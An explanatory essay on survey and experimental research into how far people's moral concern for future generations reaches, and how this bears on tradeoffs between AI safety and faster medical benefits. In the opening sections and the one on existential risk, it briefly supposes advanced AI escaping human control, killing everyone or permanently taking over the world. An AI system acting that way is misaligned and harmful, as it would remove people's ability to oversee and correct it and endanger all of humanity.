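# How far ordinary people's concern for the future extends, and what that means for AI risk priorities

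## Why it matters how far people's concern reaches

People commonly say that future generations matter, but they also favour relatives over strangers, their own country over others, and the present over the next century. Psychologists, economists and philosophers study how these attitudes fit together, especially how far into the future ordinary people's moral concern extends. Having moral concern for someone means giving that person's interests some weight in one's own decisions.

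Artificial intelligence has made this a practical question. Some researchers and company heads believe that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or permanently take away humanity's power over its own affairs. Many of them also expect such systems to cure diseases. A government that slows AI down to make it safer may therefore protect people who do not yet exist but delay benefits such as cures for people alive today. Whether the public would accept that tradeoff depends partly on how much it cares about future people.

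People who want to slow or stop AI often base their case on how much humanity could lose. In *Stop!* (November 2026), the technology investor Geoff Ralston pleaded with the companies building the most advanced systems to halt, arguing that humanity's future is not theirs to gamble with. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the harm from regulating AI too much minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She adds that a halt would be unlikely to last very long, because people would not forget such a valuable technology.

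Their opponents appeal to the interests of people alive now. They argue that most people care chiefly about themselves and their families, as their spending and their choices about children suggest, and that delay would deprive those families of medical progress that advanced AI could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A writer on the discussion site LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, considers never building such AI worse than running a moderate risk of catastrophe.

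Some people are drawn to both positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability but also recalled that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Ralston answers the medical argument by arguing that specialised models, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, can save lives without a general superintelligence. If he is right, much of the conflict disappears. It remains if the great medical gains require the dangerous systems, and resolving it then depends partly on how far people's concern for the future extends.

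In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that no democratic government could keep up a policy founded on the overwhelming importance of future generations, because most people's concern for the existence of those generations is limited. This limited concern is central to their case. Evidence about what ordinary people care about can bear on the claim, but "limited" might mean several things.

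### Horizon, weight and sacrifice

A person's moral horizon is the most distant future generation for which they have any moral concern. Weight is how strong that concern is at each distance, compared with their concern for people alive today. Sacrifice is what they would actually give up for future people, such as money, convenience or years of waiting for a new treatment. Writers on both sides of the AI debate tend to conflate the three.

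People usually give a benefit less weight the further away its recipient is, in time or in social distance. This is called discounting. Someone can be distant in one way and close in the other. A great-grandchild is distant in time but close in kinship, and a baby born today on another continent is the reverse. A person who speaks warmly of "the future" may therefore be thinking only of their own descendants.

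A person whose concern reaches further into the future can still give the future less weight overall. Suppose that all generations are the same size and that each covers everyone born within a 25-year period, as in the main surveys. Anna cares about every future generation, but she gives the next one half the weight of the present one, the one after that a quarter, and keeps halving. The tenth generation, 250 years away, gets 1/1,024. These weights add up to 1, so all future generations together count for as much as the present one in Anna's thinking. Ben gives full weight to each of the next four generations, which cover a century, and none to later ones, so the future counts for four times as much as the present generation in his.

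Anna's halving corresponds to a discount rate of about 3% a year, which is similar to the rates US agencies use. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses annual rates of 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. At 7%, a benefit 25 years away counts for about 18% of what it would count for today, and a benefit a century away for roughly 0.1%. The official rationale is that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, and that people have a "pure time preference", meaning that they care less about things simply because they happen later. Only the second reason has to do with concern, so a government's discount rate is not a measure of how much its citizens care about their descendants.

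People's willingness to make sacrifices depends on more than how much weight they give the unborn. Someone who gives the unborn full weight may still refuse to pay a tax for AI safety because money is short, because the government might waste it, or because the payment would achieve nothing unless other countries paid too. Others may gladly pay the tax for reasons that have little to do with the unborn.

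Researchers can learn what people want from their stated preferences or their revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they want, for instance when an interviewer asks how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Revealed preferences are what people's choices suggest they want, such as how much they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and they may give the answer that makes them look good. Real choices involve trade-offs, but they reflect income, habit and beliefs about what works as well as concern. Few purchases protect people who will be alive in 2300, so spending reveals little about how much anyone cares about them.

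Seth Herd's 2024 essay *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* illustrates how easily different reasons for neglecting the future can be confused. Herd argues that people usually barely care about possibilities even twenty years out, citing the steep discounting found in studies of decisions and ordinary political and economic practice. Much of this is evidence about how little people will sacrifice for the future. They might sacrifice little because their concern doesn't reach far, because it reaches far but is weak, or because they care but believe nothing done today would help. An advocate of AI safety would have to answer each of these differently. People who believe nothing would help need a persuasive plan, but their values wouldn't have to change.

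### The two parts of what a catastrophe would destroy

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to Bostrom, who in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) wrote of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development. Shulman and Thornley say such a disaster would be so bad because it could kill billions of people and because it could end or permanently cripple civilisation. The value of preventing an AI catastrophe therefore lies in both the lives of people now alive and the future that humanity would otherwise lose.

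A war that killed five billion people would be a disaster for people alive today, but it would destroy comparatively little of humanity's long-term future if the survivors' descendants recovered after a thousand years. An AI system that took permanent control of the world and left everyone living in comfort would do little harm to people alive today but destroy much of that future. In the scenario that dominates public argument, AI kills everybody and both are lost, so people who agree about the policy can have quite different reasons for it.

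On some assumptions, the second part is far larger than the first. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any time, which allows for at least 10 million billion lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom states that the calculation assumes a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists.

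Longtermism is a more modest claim than the conclusion of this arithmetic. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *‘Longtermism’*, settled in 2021 on an informal definition: the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. A person could accept the weaker view and still refuse to impose large costs on the living for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never tolerate such costs.

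The person-affecting view, which rejects Bostrom's premise, holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the debate over when to build advanced AI, those are the people alive now. Someone who never exists cannot suffer a loss, so the view does not count the 10 million billion possible lives. A person who holds it may still care as much about a stranger in another country as about a brother. The view can also give the future weight indirectly, because many living people want their families, their country or their species to continue, and anyone who counts the wishes of the living has to count that one.

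Someone who cares only about people alive now can still want AI safety. Suppose a woman named Maria cares only about the living members of her household, who are herself, her husband, their two children and her ill mother. Suppose also that AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone in the next few years, and that a safety rule would cut this to 2%. Each of the five people gains one percentage point of survival, so the rule prevents 0.05 deaths in the household on average. If the rule also delays a new treatment by a year, raising the mother's chance of dying by two percentage points, that adds 0.02 deaths. The rule still prevents 0.03 deaths on balance, so Maria supports it.

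Now weaken the rule so that it lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. It prevents 0.01 deaths in the household and still costs 0.02, and Maria opposes it. Her neighbour has an identical household but also minds whether humanity has a future, enough to think its loss as bad as ten further deaths in the family. For the neighbour the weaker rule is worth 0.002 × 15, or 0.03, and she supports it. Concern for the future made no difference to the first vote and decided the second. (Counting years of life instead of deaths would alter these sums, and a treatment that added centuries of life would alter them a great deal.)

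The essayist Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thinks real choices very seldom resemble the second vote. He invents a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. Alexander notes that nobody is offering anyone this choice, and that on actual decisions a thoughtful person with a short horizon and a longtermist mostly agree. That seems fair for inexpensive measures such as research grants. It is less convincing for a delay of many years to a technology that might cure the dying, because living people would lose a lot and the two parts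 of the value may well favor different choices.

### Why the date of the danger matters

Alexander's main argument is that if transformative AI arrives within a few decades, AI that does not share human aims might kill "you and everyone you know", so an advocate who begins with descendants in the year 30,000 is making it harder to persuade people. Such expectations, which can alarm even people who don't care about the distant future, are now common among those who work on the subject. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged 58, wrote in *full speed ahead* (2026) about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him.

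Shulman and Thornley estimate that if governments prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. The rest would go to children born in between, most of them the children and grandchildren of those same people. A strict person-affecting view that counts only people alive today would leave out a child born in 2030 who dies in 2035. Someone who finds that absurd can count everyone alive at the time of the disaster and still see no value in creating more people.

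The later a catastrophe comes, the fewer of today's adults will be alive to suffer it. Many will have died of other causes by 2060, and practically all by 2150. The case for spending money now to prevent a catastrophe in 2150 therefore rests entirely on concern for people not yet born, so it matters a great deal whether the public's concern extends two generations ahead or twenty.

Even if the danger from AI is near, there is still a case against caution, because cancer and old age will certainly kill many living people in the same decades. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive present citizens of cures for diseases. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that people who come to see the importance of AI without caring about the long-term future may notice how much they personally stand to gain, decide that the risk is small by comparison, and want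 AI sooner. He also foresaw that if progress slowed and the danger moved further off, people who had joined the cause to save their own lives would have little reason to stay. So far progress has sped up instead. Amodei, explaining why he now wants a slower pace, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer of 2026.

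## How many future generations people count, and how much

Psychologists have only recently tried to find out how far into the future people's moral concern extends. Earlier studies asked about people 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years away, which left long gaps, and economists ran laboratory games in which a "generation" was a round of play. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) instead asked 3,876 Americans about generations of 25 years each. Their reference point was a principle often attributed to the founding law of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, that people should consider how every decision will affect the seventh generation to come, which is about 175 years away.

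### How far ahead society should look

In one of five online studies, 603 people read that most people share a universal value, "the obligation to protect the world for future generations", and differ only in how many generations they think about. They then typed into an empty box how many generations "we" should have in mind in collective decisions. Another 593 people answered the same question about governments making laws.

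Law and colleagues also looked for a time-impartial minority, whose concern for future people is high and does not fall with distance in time. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) call this trait "impartial intergenerational beneficence". Respondents rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with seven statements of concern for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million years from now. They count as time-impartial if they score above 75 for people 1,000 years away, and no lower for the later dates. About one in five American respondents meets this standard.

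Time-impartial people differ from others in their behaviour as well as in their answers to one questionnaire. They donate more to charities that benefit the future and are more willing to do tedious mental work to raise money for them. They also judge someone who helps many people in the future to be more moral and trustworthy than someone who helps fewer people closer to the present, whereas most people make the opposite judgement.

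For collective decisions, respondents outside the minority gave an average of about 9 generations, and those in it about 19. For government decisions, the averages were 8 and 14. The gap between the groups remained after Law and colleagues adjusted for age, politics, religiosity and social status.

The answers behind these averages varied widely. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 17 generations for the majority's answers on collective decisions and 32 for the minority's. Since nobody could answer less than zero, a standard deviation of 17 around an average of 9 means that a few people gave very large numbers. If 90 people out of 100 answered 4 and the other ten answered 54, the average would be 9 and the standard deviation 15, close to what the researchers found, yet nobody would have answered 9. The median, or middle answer, would be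 4. Law and colleagues plot medians in their charts but base their main conclusions on averages, so it would be a misreading to say that most people answered nine generations.

To qualify for the time-impartial group, people had to express as much concern for those living a million years (40,000 generations) from now as for those living 1,000 years from now. Yet on average the group wanted society to consider only 19 generations, or 475 years, less than half the shortest time span on the qualifying questionnaire. They may have answered according to how far ahead society can sensibly plan, since nobody can foresee how a law passed today will affect the year 5000. If so, the number of generations a person wants a legislature to consider is a poor guide to how far that person's concern extends. Law and colleagues acknowledge that people may intend such numbers literally, symbolically or as an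 aspiration.

### Unlimited concern and a fixed budget

Another method is to ask people directly about their concern. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the image of a moral circle that expands as people come to care about more distant beings, and psychologists have turned it into a scale with four positions. The inner circle scores 3, the outer circle 2, the fringes of concern 1, and anything outside the boundary 0. In the largest of the five studies, Law and colleagues asked 1,029 participants to place the present generation and each of the next 50 on this scale. Participants could put all 51 in the inner circle, so they didn't have to trade concern for one generation against concern for another.

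Among people outside the time-impartial minority who had received no prior instruction, average concern stayed at 1 or higher through the seventh generation and fell to 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues consider this a striking match with the Haudenosaunee principle and describe concern beyond the seventh generation as near zero. That description is too strong, because the standard deviation for the eighth generation was 0.89. With an average of 0.92, a spread that large means some people still placed that generation in the outer circle or closer while others had excluded it. The seventh generation is just the last one whose average met the cutoff the researchers had chosen. They also report that people felt at least some concern for about 30 generations on average, more than four times as many.

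The time-impartial minority's average rating stayed above 1 out of 3 for all 50 generations, but for the fiftieth it was only 1.22, closer to the fringes of concern than to the centre. Calling these people "impartial" could therefore mislead. The questionnaire that identifies them compares future people only with one another, not with people alive today. Someone who cares equally about people in the years 3000 and 1,000,000 can qualify even if they care much more about the living.

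Two supplementary studies covered 100 future generations, in bands of five. In one, participants divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and the later bands. On average, they gave more than half to the present generation, which would have received about one point if all 101 generations had been treated equally. In the other, participants rated their obligation to each band from 0 to 10, where 10 equaled their obligation to the present generation. Average obligation fell to half its present level at around 30 generations. Obligation lasted for about twice as many generations as concern did, so people may accept a duty to descendants for whom they feel very little concern.

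The fixed budget is a better model of choices in which helping future people means giving something up now, such as earlier access to new treatments. The four-position scale doesn't require participants to take from one group to give to another. But the budget exaggerates the conflict for many other policies. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may benefit both present and future people, but participants dividing 100 points could not express that. Many may also have put a large number in the first box and smaller and smaller numbers in the rest, without thinking about what a ratio of fifty to one would mean.

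### A short exercise that widened the horizon

Before using the scale, about half of the people in the moral circle study completed an exercise from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and hearing a child who would later walk the same path. After deciding whether to pick up the shards, they read that it makes no difference whether the child would be cut in a week, a decade or a century, because harm is harm whenever it occurs. They then read three principles: that future lives have as much value as present ones, that people should consider the long-term effects of their actions, and that the living have a responsibility to make later lives better. Finally, they spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do for future generations.

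The researchers estimated that people who skipped the exercise extended their concern 250 years ahead, and those who completed it 1,000 years. Average concern for future generations rose much less than this fourfold increase suggests, by about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually regard as a small to medium effect. The increase in years was probably so large because average concern declined slowly and lay close to the cut-off, so a small rise moved the point where it fell below the cut-off many generations further out.

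Concern for the present generation also rose, so the exercise did not work by shifting sympathy from the living to the unborn. Law and colleagues take this as a sign that moral concern may not be a limited resource. The result is in some tension with the task of dividing 100 points, which the researchers designed to make concern limited.

It is hard to tell how much of the change was sincere, because participants had just read that future lives matter equally, and some may have given the answers that seemed to be wanted. In *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries* (2025), Syropoulos reports that brief exercises can also broaden moral concern outside the United States. Results from more countries make a fluke less likely, but participants there may also have given the answers that seemed to be wanted. The 2025 experiment also measured concern straight after the exercise, and its designers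 list how long the effect lasts among the open questions.

### What Americans believe about one another

All five samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each was between 63% and 73% White. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) used two new Prolific samples of about 500 people each, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and party so that they resembled the US population. One sample gave their own views, and the other guessed what other Americans think on average. Answers on decisions could range from 0 to 50 generations. For moral concern, the researchers used the four-position scale again and recorded the generation at which a person's concern fell to zero and stayed there.

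| Question | Own view: average (standard deviation) | Guess about other Americans: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation at which moral concern reaches zero | 28 (21) | 21 (20) |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 17 (17) | 13 (15) |
| Generations that government should consider | 16 (16) | 13 (14) |

In The Conversation, two of the researchers convert the horizon of 28 generations to roughly 700 years and attribute it to Americans "on average". Here too, the average may describe hardly anyone. If half the respondents had lost all concern at the seventh generation and the other half at the forty-ninth, the average would be 28 and the standard deviation 21, as in the survey. The real answers were surely more varied, but answers spread evenly from 0 to 50 would have a standard deviation of only about 14, so many respondents must have been near one end or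 the other. Those who still felt some concern for the fiftieth generation could not report a longer horizon, and for them the figure is too low.

If the averages combine two distinct groups, that matters for policy. A population in which everyone cared about the next 28 generations might support a moderate long-term programme. A population split between people who stop caring after a century or two and people who never stop would include strong supporters of such a programme, but also many people who saw no point in it.

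The guesses were lower on all three questions, by about 7, 4 and 3 generations. Law, Young and Syropoulos interpret this as pluralistic ignorance, in which people hold a common view but believe it is rare. Americans also underestimate support for climate policies. People who think they are in a small minority may keep quiet or decide not to campaign. If people keep quiet about their concern for descendants for this reason, a government could conclude that nobody cares about the long term.

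Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers treated the actual averages as exact when comparing the guesses with them, but the differences remain significant after allowing for sampling error in both. The gap may still be smaller than it looks, because a few very long horizons can raise an average above the typical answer. Someone who correctly guesses a typical American's answer would then give a number below the average, and the test would count it as an underestimate.

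Law and colleagues also argue that respondents were probably not feigning concern to fit in, because they reported more of it than people expect of others. This rules out only pretence meant to fit in. People often like to appear better than average, and feigning concern for that reason would produce the same gap.

### Why the number moves

The questions about decisions were nearly the same in the 2025 and 2026 surveys. In 2025, with the two groups of respondents combined, people counted an average of about 11 future generations for collective decisions and 9 for government decisions. In 2026, the averages were 17 and 16. Americans are unlikely to have extended their concern by half or more in so short a time.

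A likelier explanation is that the format affected the answers. The 2025 respondents were given an empty box, and the 2026 respondents were given a range that ended at 50. Someone with no firm opinion may take the range as a hint about what is normal, and 15 looks modest on that scale. The 2026 respondents also rated 51 generations in the same survey, which could have made distant ones seem more relevant, particularly if the rating came first.

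The 2025 figures were lower, even though other differences between the surveys should have raised them. The 2025 question opened by calling the duty to future generations universal, which invites people to show that they share it. It also had no upper limit, whereas the 2026 limit of 50 prevented the huge answers that pull up an average. The cause of the gap remains unproven because the samples also differed and nobody assigned people to a format at random.

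When Americans give a number of future generations, the average spans centuries and goes well beyond their grandchildren. Whether that average is 9 or 17 generations depends at least partly on how researchers ask the question, so the surveys cannot reliably support an argument about AI policy that depends on a precise number.

### The weight of a later life

Economists try to measure how much weight people give to future lives by asking them to choose between helping someone now and helping more people later. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, put such choices to more than 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. Respondents chose between two equally expensive programmes to prevent deaths from pollution, one saving 100 lives this year and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewers then asked again after making the rejected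 programme more attractive or the chosen one less so. Other households were asked about delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

To turn such choices into a yearly discount rate, Cropper and colleagues assumed that people apply the same rate every year. The weight of a life saved after a delay is then

w = e^(−δT)

where T is the delay in years, δ is the yearly rate and e is about 2.718. A weight of 1 would mean that the later life counts as much as a life saved today. For a delay of 25 years, the median respondent's rate was 7.4%. Multiplying 0.074 by 25 gives 1.85, and e^(−1.85) is about 0.16. One life saved in 25 years therefore counts for about 16% of a life saved now, and it takes slightly more than six later lives to match one present life.

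| Delay in years | Later lives that match one life saved now (median) | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

If people used one rate throughout, the last column would show the same figure in every row. Someone who kept to 7.4% for a century would require about 1,600 later lives for each present one, but the median respondent required 44. Most of the decline in weight happens in the first 25 years, when the number of lives required rises about sixfold. The number then somewhat less than doubles in the next 25 years and quadruples over the following 50. So after the first generation, the median respondent roughly halves the weight of a life with each further generation, as the imaginary Anna did throughout.

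Psychologists often describe such a pattern with a hyperbolic formula. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) gives the formula for money as V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value, A the later amount, D the delay and k a measure of impatience. If k is 0.2 a year, the formula implies that 2, 3, 6, 11 and 21 later lives match one present life at the five delays. These numbers are close to the observed medians up to 50 years, but at 100 years the formula gives less than half the observed number. The fit is limited evidence for the formula, because the medians come from three surveys in different places and no household answered at every delay.

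Opinions again varied widely. When asked to choose, 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 a century from now, and 38% preferred saving 100 now to saving 4,000 in 25 years. At the other extreme, about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. Some of them mentioned responsibility to future generations, though others may have believed that the future was getting too little help and needed the programme more.

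The reasons people gave suggest that the rates don't measure concern alone. In the Washington-area survey, which used delays of 25 to 100 years, interviewers asked people who always chose the present programme why they did so. About 32% said people should live day by day, which sounds like a real preference for the present. Another 31% expected technological progress to provide a way to save the future victims, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Someone who thinks a later generation will have a cheap cure can value its members as much as people alive today and still choose to save those who have no cure. Only 6.5% mentioned that the life saved might be their own or a relative's.

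Impatience may also have affected the answers. Over five years, the median discount rate was 17% for lives and 20% for money, and people who insisted on taking $10,000 at once instead of a larger sum later also discounted lives more steeply. The similarity reassured Cropper and colleagues, because US officials already discounted lives and costs at the same rate. But it also suggests that the answers may be a poor guide to moral views, since how soon someone wants a lottery prize has no obvious bearing on what a stranger's life is worth in 2050.

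### How the question creates the answer

Decision researcher Shane Frederick tested how far such results depend on the question. In a 2003 survey of 401 people, he compared seven ways of asking about lives saved now and lives saved later. The answers differed greatly, and in many versions they showed no preference for the present generation. One version had people choose between two programmes, as Cropper and colleagues had done. Another, called matching, asked how many future lives would have to be saved to be as good as saving a given number of present ones. According to Hardisty and colleagues, matching produced lower discount rates than choosing.

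Frederick suspected that asking people to choose between saving 100 lives now and a larger number later suggests an answer to them. Because the question offers more lives in exchange for delay, respondents may infer that the interviewer thinks delay matters and that a sensible person would want compensation for it. In a matching task, respondents supply the later number themselves, so those who think lives count equally whenever they are saved can give the same number.

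Matching and choice questions each have an advantage. In their own experiments on money, with delays of up to 50 years, Hardisty and colleagues confirmed that matching gave people fewer hints about the expected answer. But choice questions better predicted what people did outside the survey, such as whether they smoked or paid off their credit cards. The steeper rates from choice questions could therefore be more useful for forecasting how voters will react to a real choice between present and future benefits, even if the wording partly produces those rates. Nobody has tested which method better predicts behaviour when the questions are about lives saved a century from now, and it is hard to see what behaviour such a test could use.

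Frederick's results make it hard to infer a single discount rate from the public's answers. Cropper and colleagues' median respondent valued a life a century away at one forty-fourth of a life today, but people who answered some of Frederick's questions valued future lives at least as much as present ones. An advocate could honestly cite either result as evidence of what ordinary people think.

### Feeling less for the same pain

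People might give future suffering less weight because they expect it to hurt less, or because it distresses them less even though they expect it to hurt just as much. Coleman and DeSteno, in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, separated these explanations in four experiments with 4,698 participants. In the simplest experiment, 399 people read about a woman named Mary who breaks her ankle while jogging. Each person read a version set either in 2022, when the study took place, or in 2047, then rated from 1 to 9 how distressed they felt and how much pain Mary was in.

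People who read about Mary's pain in 2047 felt less distress than those who read about it in 2022, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but their estimates of her pain did not differ reliably. The same thing happened with 672 other people when Mary had wheezing and chest tightness instead. In both experiments, people estimated slightly less pain in the future, so they may not expect exactly equal pain, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in empathy was larger and more consistent.

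This finding limits what argument can achieve. The people in these experiments mostly accepted that a broken ankle would be just as painful for future people, but felt less about it anyway. Telling them that the pain is the same is therefore unlikely to change their minds, though it might change the mind of someone who wrongly believed that future people would suffer less.

Vividness appears to be part of the reason. In another experiment, participants read about Mary falling ill 200 years from now, and some spent 30 seconds picturing her expression and the sounds she was making. Their empathy rose to about the level of people who had read about a present-day Mary. The Swedish allocation experiment in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* suggests that social distance may also contribute.

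People who had read about Mary's future illness felt less for her than those who had read about her present illness, but they agreed more strongly that the lives of people born 25 to 100 years from now deserve equal value. Their average agreement was 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.8 in the other group. Thinking about one future sufferer seems to have made future people in general more real to them. But when asked to choose between treating 3 people now and 300 people in 50 years, participants on average leaned towards the 3. At that ratio, Cropper and colleagues' median respondent would easily have chosen the future patients.

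In the largest experiment, which used real money, Coleman and DeSteno let 2,448 people donate any part of $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution, and carried out the decisions of five chosen at random. Half read that the charity would help people with respiratory illness today, and half that it would help people 200 years from now. The average donation was $10.50 for the present and $9.89 for the future, a difference of only 6%. If donations are treated as a measure of how much weight people give each group, the discount rate is about 0.03% a year, less than a hundredth of the rate that Cropper and colleagues found over a century.

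That would be a careless use of the figures, because many people give a comfortable fraction of $20 to any good cause, regardless of the size of the benefit. But the experiments also differed in what participants had to compare. Cropper and colleagues' respondents could save future lives only by letting people die now. Donors to the clean air charity read about one set of beneficiaries and gave from their own bonus.

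## Relatives and strangers

Family ties may explain part of people's concern for the future. Parents spend far more on their own children than on other people's, and some of this partiality might carry over to grandchildren and later descendants. But family ties weaken with each generation, so concern based on them may not extend very far into the future.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how a gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread, even if helping leaves the carriers with fewer offspring. It tends to spread when

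rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both carry the same copy of a gene through descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a grandchild or a niece, and 1/8 for a first cousin. A gene that led a woman to have one child fewer would therefore spread if her help gave her sister more than two extra children, or her cousin more than eight.

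The rule concerns which genes become common. It does not imply that people calculate relatedness, want to spread their genes, or love a niece half as much as a daughter. Natural selection could have favoured any feeling that led people to help relatives often enough, such as attachment to those they grew up with or cared for. People form the same attachments to adopted children and friends.

Hamilton's rule is an especially poor guide to feelings about distant descendants. Our ancestors could feed a grandchild, but they could do almost nothing to benefit their own descendants three centuries later, so natural selection had little opportunity to shape how people feel about them.

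### How relatedness spreads through a family tree

A person passes on, on average, (1/2)^n of their genes to a descendant n generations later, which is 1/8 for a great-grandchild and 1/1,024 for someone in the tenth generation. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so many tenth-generation descendants carry none of that person's DNA.

Each descendant shares less, but there may be more of them. If everyone in the line has f children, there are f^n descendants in generation n, and their shares add up to

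f^n × (1/2)^n = (f/2)^n

| Children per person | Descendants in generation 10 | Summed share, generation 1 | Summed share, generation 5 | Summed share, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 110 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 6,340 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

If someone valued descendants strictly by relatedness, and each person in their line had two children, they would care as much about the whole tenth generation as about their own two children together, because each generation would have twice as many people, each counting half as much. Anna, in the introduction, instead gave each whole generation half the weight of the one before, even though the generations were the same size.

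If each person has 1.6 children, the total share of a person's genes carried by their descendants falls by a fifth each generation, or about 0.9% a year. If the person's own genes count as 1, all future generations together add up to 4, and the first three make up about half of that. Relatedness can therefore support a short horizon only in a shrinking family.

Family trees also merge. If a line doubled every generation, its twenty-fourth generation, about 600 years on, would have 16.8 million places, more than the population of Sweden today. Some people must fill more than one place, because distant cousins have children together. If a Swede's line survives that long and its members marry widely, it will include most of the population, and so will the neighbours' lines. Someone who cares only about their own descendants in the year 2600 would then have to care about nearly everyone in the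 country.

### Whom people favour today

Psychologists use a task called social discounting to measure how generosity declines with social distance. Participants imagine the people they know in order of closeness, from number 1, such as a spouse or child, to number 100, a stranger. They then choose between money for themselves and money for one of these people. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the amount participants would forgo to give someone $75 fell as a hyperbolic function of that person's distance. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, a study of exceptional altruists, gives the formula as

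v = V₀/(1 + kN)

where v is the sum a participant would forgo, V₀ its value before any discounting, N the other person's position on the list, and k how steeply generosity falls. If V₀ is $75 and k is 0.05, the participant would give up about $71 for the closest person, $37.50 for the twentieth and $12.50 for the hundredth. The formula has the same form as the one psychologists use for delayed rewards, with social distance in place of time.

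Most of these choices involve imaginary money, but this may not matter much. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* found no significant difference between the rates for real and imaginary rewards. People behave similarly when the stakes are physical. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for someone else. The participant's own pain was the worse of the two in half of the choices, so a person who cared equally about both would have picked the other's pain half of the time. Participants picked it 40% of the time when the other was the person closest to them, 50% for the fifth closest and 57% for the forty-fifth. They put the person closest to them ahead of themselves and were only mildly selfish towards distant acquaintances.

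These lists rank people by closeness, so a close friend can come before a brother. *Putting a premium on altruism*, a study of South African students, reports that only a handful of social discounting experiments have shown that kinship matters.

A physical test separates kinship from closeness somewhat better. In *Kinship and altruism* (2007), people in two cultures held a tiring position called a "wall-sit" to benefit relatives. *At 4.5 but not 5.5 years, children favor kin* explains that the longer participants held the position, the more money they won for someone else. They held it longer for closer relatives, and the experimenters ruled out sexual attraction, expected favours in return and differences between generations as explanations. But effort did not rise in exact proportion to relatedness, so Hamilton's r is at best a rough guide to how much people will endure for a relative.

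Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that participants travelled further to see closer kin. Among distant relatives, relatedness made no difference once the researchers had adjusted for emotional closeness. But participants travelled further to see parents, children and siblings than emotional closeness could explain.

If the same holds for descendants, parents may favour their children partly regardless of how close they feel to them, but favouring more distant kin depends on having a relationship with them. Nobody has a relationship with a descendant in the tenth generation, so any special feeling for that person has to come from imagination or from the idea of a family line.

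### Does the preference for kin last?

In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran five studies, with 1,652 participants in total, to test whether people still favour those close to them when everyone involved lives in the future. Participants felt more concern and obligation towards people living sooner than towards people living later, and were more willing to help those living sooner. This bias towards the present was stronger for socially close people than for socially distant ones, and stronger for humans than for animals and the rest of nature.

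Suppose a participant rates their obligation to a relative today at 90 out of 100 and to a stranger at 40. For a relative and a stranger several centuries ahead, the ratings are 50 and 35. Both ratings are lower, but the relative's started higher and fell further, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 15 and the participant treats a distant descendant almost like a stranger.

A narrower gap in points doesn't by itself prove that kinship matters less. If both ratings had halved, to 45 and 20, the gap would also have shrunk, but the relative would still receive 2.25 times as much concern as the stranger. Ratings of strangers also start nearer the bottom of the scale, so they have less room to fall.

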